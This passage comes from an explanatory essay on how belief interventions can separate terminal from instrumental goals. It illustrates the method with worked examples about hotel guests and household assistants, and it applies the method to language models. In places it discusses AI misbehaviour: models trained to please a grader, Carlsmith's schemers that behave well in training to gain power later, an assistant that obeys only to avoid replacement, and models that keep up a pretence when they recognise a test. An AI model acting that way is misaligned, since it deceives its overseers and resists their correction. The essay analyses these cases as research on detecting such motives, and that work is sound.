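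A researcher could check some of these possibilities by asking the model directly whether it still remembers the grader's preferences and accepts that the scores have no effect, although the leadership-pleasing model's answers about the EU show that this check has limits. The researcher could also teach other copies of the model that the scores count for only half of the training. If the gap shrank steadily as the scores mattered less, extending the line to where the scores count for nothing would give an estimate for a model that fully believed they didn't matter, as it did for Ben's swim.

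The test would also need models whose motives the researcher already knew. When Højmark and colleagues made their grader-pleasing model, they rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing the grader appeared as a goal in itself. That model could serve as the terminal case if its training had given it that goal. A researcher would still have to train a counterpart that pleases the grader only when the scores affect what happens to it, and then check whether the second intervention distinguishes the two models.

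## When belief interventions mislead

An agent that keeps pursuing something after learning that it leads to nothing else seems to want it for its own sake, while one that stops seems to have wanted it only as a means. Either conclusion can be wrong. A means can look like an end: Ann still paid a little for her swim because she half-believed it would help her sleep, and a rat may keep pressing a lever out of habit. An end can also look like a means, for instance when a participant gives up something she enjoys because she thinks the experimenter wants her to.

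### Taking a means for an end

The formula w_M + d × w_E allows M to serve only one further end. If M also affects another outcome, F, its worth to the agent is:

w_M + d_E × w_E + d_F × w_F

Here d_E and d_F are the differences the agent believes M makes to the chances of E and F.

Suppose a fourth hotel guest, Gail, swims partly to sleep well and partly to stay fit. The swim itself is worth $1 to her, good sleep $10 and fitness $8. She believes swimming raises her chance of sleeping well by 50 percentage points and her chance of staying fit by 25. She will therefore pay $1 + 0.5 × $10 + 0.25 × $8 = $8.

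If a researcher convinces Gail that swimming does nothing for sleep, she will pay $3. If the researcher has considered only sleep, he or she will conclude that Gail values swimming itself at $3, although $2 of that is for fitness. The error equals d_F × w_F, and testing more guests like Gail won't reduce it. The intervention shows only that the remaining value doesn't depend on the consequences the researcher removed, so it may still depend on others.

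The researcher can expose the error by asking Gail what else she expects from swimming and removing those consequences too. Each benefit removed brings the remainder closer to w_M. An omitted cost, however, makes the remainder too low. If Gail also thought that chlorine would ruin her hair, and would pay $3 to avoid that, she would pay nothing for the swim after the news about sleep, and it would look like a pure means even though she likes it.

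The estimate can also go wrong because the news changes her belief about fitness. Suppose an article persuades Gail that swimming helps her sleep only half as much as she thought, so d_E falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The researcher draws a line through her two prices and extends it to d_E = 0, as for Ben. If k is the change in d_F divided by the change in d_E, the researcher will get:

Estimated w_E = w_E + k × w_F

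Estimated w_M = w_M + (d_F − k × d_E) × w_F

The d's in the second line are Gail's beliefs before she read the article. The correct answers are $10 for w_E and $1 for w_M.

| Effect of the article on d_F | New price | Estimated w_E | Estimated w_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.25 | $5.50 | $10.00 | $3.00 |
| Rises to 0.30 | $5.90 | $8.40 | $3.80 |
| Falls to 0.125 | $4.50 | $14.00 | $1.00 |
| Falls to 0.05 | $3.90 | $16.40 | −$0.20 |

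In the third row, both beliefs fall by half, so extending the line to d_E = 0 also takes d_F to 0, and the estimate of w_M is correct. A third price wouldn't reveal the errors in the other rows if the two beliefs kept changing in the same ratio, because the prices would still lie on a straight line. The researcher has to ask Gail about fitness before and after she reads the article.

Two changes in belief can even cancel out. Suppose Gail reads that evening swims are too strenuous to help much with sleep but are excellent exercise. If d_E falls by 0.2 and d_F rises by 0.25, swimming is worth $2 less to her for sleep and $2 more for exercise. She still pays $8, which makes it look as if she never cared about sleep.

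*Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* (Woodward, 2007) describes a medical case with the same structure. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. If the two effects were equal, taking the pill would not change the overall risk. A researcher could find the direct effect only by holding pregnancy fixed with a separate intervention. Woodward connects this idea of direct causation to people's ability to separate means from ends. In Gail's case, the researcher could add a second article that keeps her belief about fitness at 25 points whatever she reads about sleep.

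An experiment can also turn a means into an end. John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* that people first want money for what it buys, and that some come to want it for itself. Suppose the hotel lets Ann swim every evening for a month before telling her that swimming doesn't help her sleep. She didn't enjoy swimming for its own sake at first, but by then that enjoyment may be worth $3 to her. The hotel could correctly conclude that she now swims partly for its own sake, but not that she always did. To check whether the month of swimming made the difference, it could give other guests the same news on their first day. A researcher studying a language model could similarly test versions saved at several points in training.

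A belief intervention can't reveal when potential shaping has made a means look like an end, because the shaping doesn't change the agent's choices.

### Taking an end for a means

In the last row of the table, the article makes Gail doubt nearly everything she has heard about swimming. The researcher concludes that she slightly dislikes it, although she would pay $1 to swim for pleasure.

Bailey, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference on human behaviour*, call an intervention fat-handed if it changes other causes of the outcome besides the one under study. For example, a new diet may change a person's intake of both calories and vitamins. If both affect body weight, a change in weight doesn't show how much of it the calories caused. Assigning the diet at random doesn't solve this, because everyone who gets it experiences both changes.

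The sentence that Ward and colleagues added to GPT-4's translation task was fat-handed in this way because it also named the harmful subject. Bad news can have a similar side effect by changing a person's mood. If Gail has slept badly for months, hearing that swimming won't help her sleep may leave her too discouraged to enjoy swimming. To check for this, the researcher could give other guests equally discouraging news about something unrelated and see whether they stop swimming too.

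Bailey and colleagues recommend measuring side effects and comparing interventions whose side effects are likely to differ. News that the hotel has soundproofed its bedrooms would set d_E to 0 without making Gail doubt that swimming keeps her fit. She would pay $3 after this news, whereas the estimate from the article was −$0.20. From this difference, the researcher could tell that at least one of the interventions had changed something besides d_E. Two interventions that gave the same estimate might still share a side effect or leave out the same end. The soundproofing news, for example, leaves out fitness, so the $3 still includes it.

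### Can anyone change just one belief?

Some philosophers doubt that researchers can ever intervene cleanly on a state of mind. In *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, Eronen (2018) argues that psychological interventions are likely to be both fat-handed and soft. A soft intervention affects a variable without removing the influence of its usual causes. Giving Alice an article about vegetables is a soft intervention if her upbringing still affects what she believes after reading it.

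Markus Eronen argued in a 2020 article that researchers cannot directly change a single thought in someone's mind, and *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* (Eronen and Bringmann, 2021) restates the argument. Researchers have to use instructions, tasks or other outside influences, which usually change several thoughts and feelings together. They also have to measure the results indirectly, through what people report or do, so it is hard to check what else has changed.

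Eronen and Bringmann's main example is research on ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply. In one kind of experiment, participants resist eating cookies and then attempt a difficult puzzle. If they do badly, they may have used up their self-control. But resisting the cookies may also have made them angry or less motivated, which could explain the result just as well. When many laboratories repeated an ego-depletion experiment in 2016, the average effect was close to zero.

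The argument doesn't apply to every psychological experiment. Eronen and Bringmann accept that researchers can learn how outside influences affect people. For example, an experiment can show that reading an article makes Alice switch to ice cream. But a belief intervention needs to show that she switched because of her belief about health, which is harder.

Sometimes an intervention targets a variable that has several parts. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* gives the example of total cholesterol, which includes HDL and LDL. HDL protects against heart disease and LDL promotes it, so the effect of changing the total depends on which part changes. Similarly, Alice's belief that vegetables are healthy might combine a belief that they protect her heart with a belief that they keep her slim. Suppose she cares only about her heart, and an article convinces her that vegetables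 don't help people lose weight. She may rate vegetables as less healthy but eat just as many. A researcher who asked only for the overall rating would wrongly conclude that she values eating vegetables for its own sake.

*Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) finds this problem throughout psychology. Patients who report "impaired concentration", for instance, may mean that their mind goes blank, that unwanted thoughts interrupt them, or that they drift off topic. A questionnaire that gives all these patients the same score can hide differences in what causes their answers. In Alice's case, the researcher should ask about each health benefit separately.

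More precise methods wouldn't help where one state of mind is part of another, because changing a whole also changes some of its parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter discuss interventions that are fat-handed for this reason in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*. For example, nobody could end Alice's belief that vegetables are healthy without also changing some of her beliefs about their particular benefits.

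A broader objection comes from holism, the view that beliefs depend on one another. W. V. Quine argued that evidence tests a person's beliefs together, so a surprising observation doesn't settle which belief to give up. Donald Davidson argued that what a belief is about depends on many other beliefs. If Alice accepts that vegetables do nothing for her health, she has to explain why so many people think otherwise. She might decide that doctors exaggerate or that pesticides cancel out the benefits. If she blames pesticides, she may stop eating vegetables even if she loves them.

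But a belief intervention can change other beliefs too, as long as those changes don't separately affect what M is worth. Alice will also come to believe that she has read an article, which is harmless unless it separately influences what she has for dinner.

The researcher can also choose a story that forces few other revisions. In Marklund and colleagues' example, news of the pill would remove Alice's health reason for eating vegetables without contradicting anything she already believes about them. Or the researcher can give two groups opposite claims that are equally surprising. Comparing the groups then cancels out any side effects that the claims share, but not a side effect of only one claim. The experiments on coding models used opposite claims to deal with belief transfer.

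Isolating a belief completely could also make a test of goals misleading. Kaiserman (2018), in *Interventionism and mental surgery*, discusses John Campbell's worry that a perfectly "surgical" intervention on a mental state would suspend the person's own reasoning about it. Alice might then fail to use the new belief as she uses her others. Slocum and colleagues taught a language model a belief of this kind, an inverse cube law that it used in some tasks but not in others. A test of goals needs the new belief to be connected well enough to the agent's other beliefs to guide the agent's actions.

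### Desires that follow beliefs about what is good

News can also change what an agent values. Suppose Hana visits her grandfather every Sunday because she enjoys his company, but a cousin suspects she wants his money. The cousin tells her that their grandfather has left everything to charity because he thinks his grandchildren are greedy. If Hana stops visiting, the cousin will conclude that she wanted the money. But the insult may have made her enjoy the visits less, so that w_M fell along with d.

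The cousin could instead say that their grandfather lost his savings in a bank failure. Hana would then stop expecting an inheritance without having a reason to think less of him. Or the cousin could report the insult but say that the will hasn't changed. If Hana then stopped visiting, the loss of the money couldn't be the reason.

How common this problem is depends partly on how closely desires follow beliefs about what is good. In *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988), Lewis defends Hume's view that only desires move people to act. His opponent imagines that your philosophy department must hire either Neiss, a friendly and fair-minded old friend of yours, or Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe hiring Meane would be good. The opponent says this belief moved you to act against your desire. Lewis replies that you also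 had a desire to hire the best candidate, though a "cold" one that brought you no pleasure.

Lewis then tried to refute a precise version of the opposing view, the desire-as-belief thesis. According to this thesis, a rational person's desire for something is exactly as strong as their belief that it would be good. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, restate his argument. Besides the thesis, it assumes that learning that something is true doesn't change how much you desire it. Let p be a proposition and p° the proposition that p would be good. Together the two assumptions require that:

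P(p° | p) = P(p°)

Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that the department will hire Meane and a 60 percent chance that hiring Meane would be good, and that the two are independent. The equation then holds. Now you learn only that at least one of the two is true. The chance that hiring Meane would be good rises to 0.6 / 0.8 = 75 percent, but the chance that it would be good given that the department hires Meane is still 60 percent. The equation no longer holds, although you updated your beliefs correctly. Lewis concluded that the desire-as-belief thesis is false except in trivial cases.

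*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) replies that learning that something is true does change how much you desire it, at least in the decision theory Lewis used. That theory measures your desire for something by how welcome the news of it would be, and the more you already expect the news, the closer its value is to zero. Suppose getting a job is worth 10 more to you than not getting it. If your chance is 50 percent, hearing that you got it is worth 5 and hearing that you didn't is worth −5. If your chance is 90 percent, the figures are 1 and −9.

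The difference between getting the job and not getting it is 10 in both cases. A researcher who measured only how pleased you would be to get the job might wrongly conclude that the higher chance had made you care less about it. To avoid this mistake, the researcher should compare your reactions to both outcomes or observe what you would give up for the job.

Bradley and List defend the desire-as-belief thesis by describing each possible world in two parts, its ordinary facts and what is good in it. If a person treats the two as independent, purely factual news doesn't change their beliefs about what is good, and Lewis's contradiction doesn't arise. A belief intervention needs news that leaves those beliefs unchanged. The bank failure would qualify if Hana saw no connection between her grandfather's savings and whether he deserved her visits.

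But learning a fact may change people's values in unexpected ways. Bradley and List imagine people who are good at the high jump and poor at sprinting, and who would therefore prefer athletic ability to be judged more on jumping. If they learned that they were going to sprint well after all, they might prefer it to be judged more on sprinting, even though the news concerns only their own performance.

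A researcher who changes what Hana thinks is good may change her goals, whether Humeans or their opponents are right about desire. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that both sides should accept that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. Humeans can then say that when the belief changes, a separate desire changes with it.

### Goals that point at another's wishes

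Suppose an assistant's terminal goal is to do what Alice wants. It serves her vegetables, keeps her kitchen tidy and wakes her at seven because it believes she wants these things. Then someone tells it that she wants ice cream, likes a messy kitchen and would rather sleep until noon, and it changes all three behaviors. A researcher who had listed vegetables, tidiness and early rising as its terminal goals might wrongly conclude that its terminal goals had changed.

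Serving vegetables was an instance of that end rather than a means to it, just as holding back from yelling is an instance of being tolerant for someone who wants to be tolerant. The value of serving a dish still depends on a belief, but d is now how much serving the dish changes the chance that the assistant is doing what Alice wants.

Different ends of this kind can require the same behaviour. The table shows what three assistants would serve after hearing different news. All three begin by serving vegetables, because each believes that Alice is its owner, that she wants vegetables, and that vegetables are healthier.

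| What the assistant is told | Wants Alice to be healthy | Wants to do what Alice wants | Wants to do what its owner wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice now wants ice cream | Vegetables | Ice cream | Ice cream |
| Alice now wants ice cream, but her brother owns the assistant and wants her to eat vegetables | Vegetables | Ice cream | Vegetables |
| Ice cream is healthier, but Alice still wants vegetables | Ice cream | Vegetables | Vegetables |

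No single piece of news distinguishes all three goals. After giving the assistant the first two pieces, the researcher would know whether its terminal goal concerned Alice's health, Alice's wishes or its owner's wishes, if these were the only possibilities. Another assistant might follow its owner's wishes only to avoid being replaced. To test for this, the researcher would have to convince it that its owner could never replace it.

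These examples suggest describing a goal so that the description stays the same when the agent's beliefs change. "Serve vegetables" is too specific for an assistant that switches to ice cream when Alice does. But "do whatever seems best" is too general, because it would fit every assistant in the table without predicting what any of them serves. The researcher should look for the most specific description that still predicts the agent's choices under all the beliefs tested.

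Agents with goals of this kind may also infer more from the news than the researcher intended. If the second assistant hears that vegetables do nothing for Alice's health, it may assume that she no longer wants them and stop serving them. The researcher might then mistake the assistant's terminal goal, doing what Alice wants, for a means of keeping her healthy. The researcher can prevent this by adding that Alice knows about the discovery and still wants vegetables.

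### Agents with no clean division between beliefs and goals

The test assumes that an agent's beliefs and goals are separate enough for a researcher to change one without changing the other. In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. A cleanly goal-directed system has something like a "goal slot" and a separate engine that works out how to achieve whatever is in the slot. If its goal were changed, the system would use the same knowledge and skill to pursue the new one.

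A messy system pursues goals through a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger. It may be hard to say which parts are terminal goals, instrumental goals, beliefs or abilities. Carlsmith relates this to "sphex-ish" behaviour, named after a wasp that became a standard example of an animal repeating a routine when it no longer helps. Such behaviour looks purposeful in familiar conditions but stops serving its apparent goal when conditions change. Carlsmith treats this as a matter of degree and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle.

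People can plan how to do a task they have never tried, but they also act without planning, as when they grab a cookie because they walked past the jar. Similarly, somebody may follow the rule "honesty is the best policy" without calculating whether honesty pays. If a researcher convinced this person that honesty would bring no benefit in a certain deal, the person might be honest anyway. They might value honesty for its own sake, or they might be following a rule that they adopted for its benefits and haven't reconsidered. Repeating the test over several months might show whether the rule weakens as the person gets used to the new belief, but a rule that never weakened would still be hard to distinguish from a terminal goal.

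In messy agents, w_M may also depend on the situation. If Gail no longer expects any benefit from swimming, she might pay $1 for a swim when the hotel asks at breakfast and $4 when it asks beside the pool, so there may be no single correct figure for w_M. The researcher could still measure how much her price fell in each place when she stopped believing that swimming helped her sleep. If it fell by $5 in both, her belief about sleep contributed the same amount in both, even though her liking for the swim varied.

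This kind of result doesn't require a separate part of the agent that stores the belief or the goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* argues that beliefs and desires ascribed in this way can be real causes, on the view that a cause is something one could change to change its effects. A researcher can therefore find that a messy agent's behaviour depends on a belief within the range of situations tested, but this gives less reason to expect the same dependence elsewhere than it would for a clean agent.

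An agent's performance can also be misleading, because its values and abilities may not be separate. Carlsmith compares two equally capable applicants for a job on a factory farm. One is a compassionate animal rights advocate who wants to give his wages to animal charities. The other cares about neither animals nor money but loves doing the work efficiently. The advocate would probably be worse at the job even when trying his best, because the animals' suffering would distress and distract him.

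Someone who judged motivation by speed might think the advocate didn't want the job. A better test would be to tell both men that the wages could never reach a charity and see who stays. The advocate should leave, and the man who loves the work should stay. So the researcher should record an agent's choice of task separately from its performance.

Carlsmith's main concern is with schemers, AI models that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer's good behaviour has to depend on calculating that it will help the schemer gain power. Carlsmith suggests that schemers may therefore need cleaner goal-directedness than models that simply learned to be helpful. If so, belief interventions should work better on schemers than on messier models, since a pure schemer should stop behaving well once it believes that doing so won't help it gain power. But Carlsmith adds that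 a schemer might keep some trained habits for a while even after taking power. A model that kept behaving well after the intervention could therefore still be a schemer, even though its good behaviour would look like a terminal goal.

The table lists the main causes of each error. Some causes can also produce the opposite error, depending on the direction of a side effect. For example, a coding model that recognizes a test may keep up a pretence or drop behaviour it would normally value.

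| Error | Cause | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means taken for an end | The agent doesn't fully accept or recall the new belief | Ann half-believes in the swim | Measure the belief and vary it by degrees |
| Means taken for an end | The researcher leaves out another end | Gail also swims for fitness | Remove the other consequences too |
| Means taken for an end | The news weakens one reason and strengthens another | Gail reads that swimming is bad for sleep but good exercise | Hold the other belief fixed |
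| Means taken for an end | A habit or rule of thumb continues | A person stays honest without calculating | Change how the agent can get the outcome, and repeat the test later |
| Means taken for an end | The means became an end before the test | Ann comes to enjoy swimming | Test other people before they start |
| End taken for a means | The news changes other beliefs or moods | Gail loses faith in swimming altogether | Compare interventions with different side effects |
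| End taken for a means | The news changes what the agent thinks is good | Hana hears her grandfather's insult | Give the insult without the change of will |
| End taken for a means | The agent takes the news as evidence of someone's wishes | The assistant thinks Alice no longer wants vegetables | State her wishes separately |
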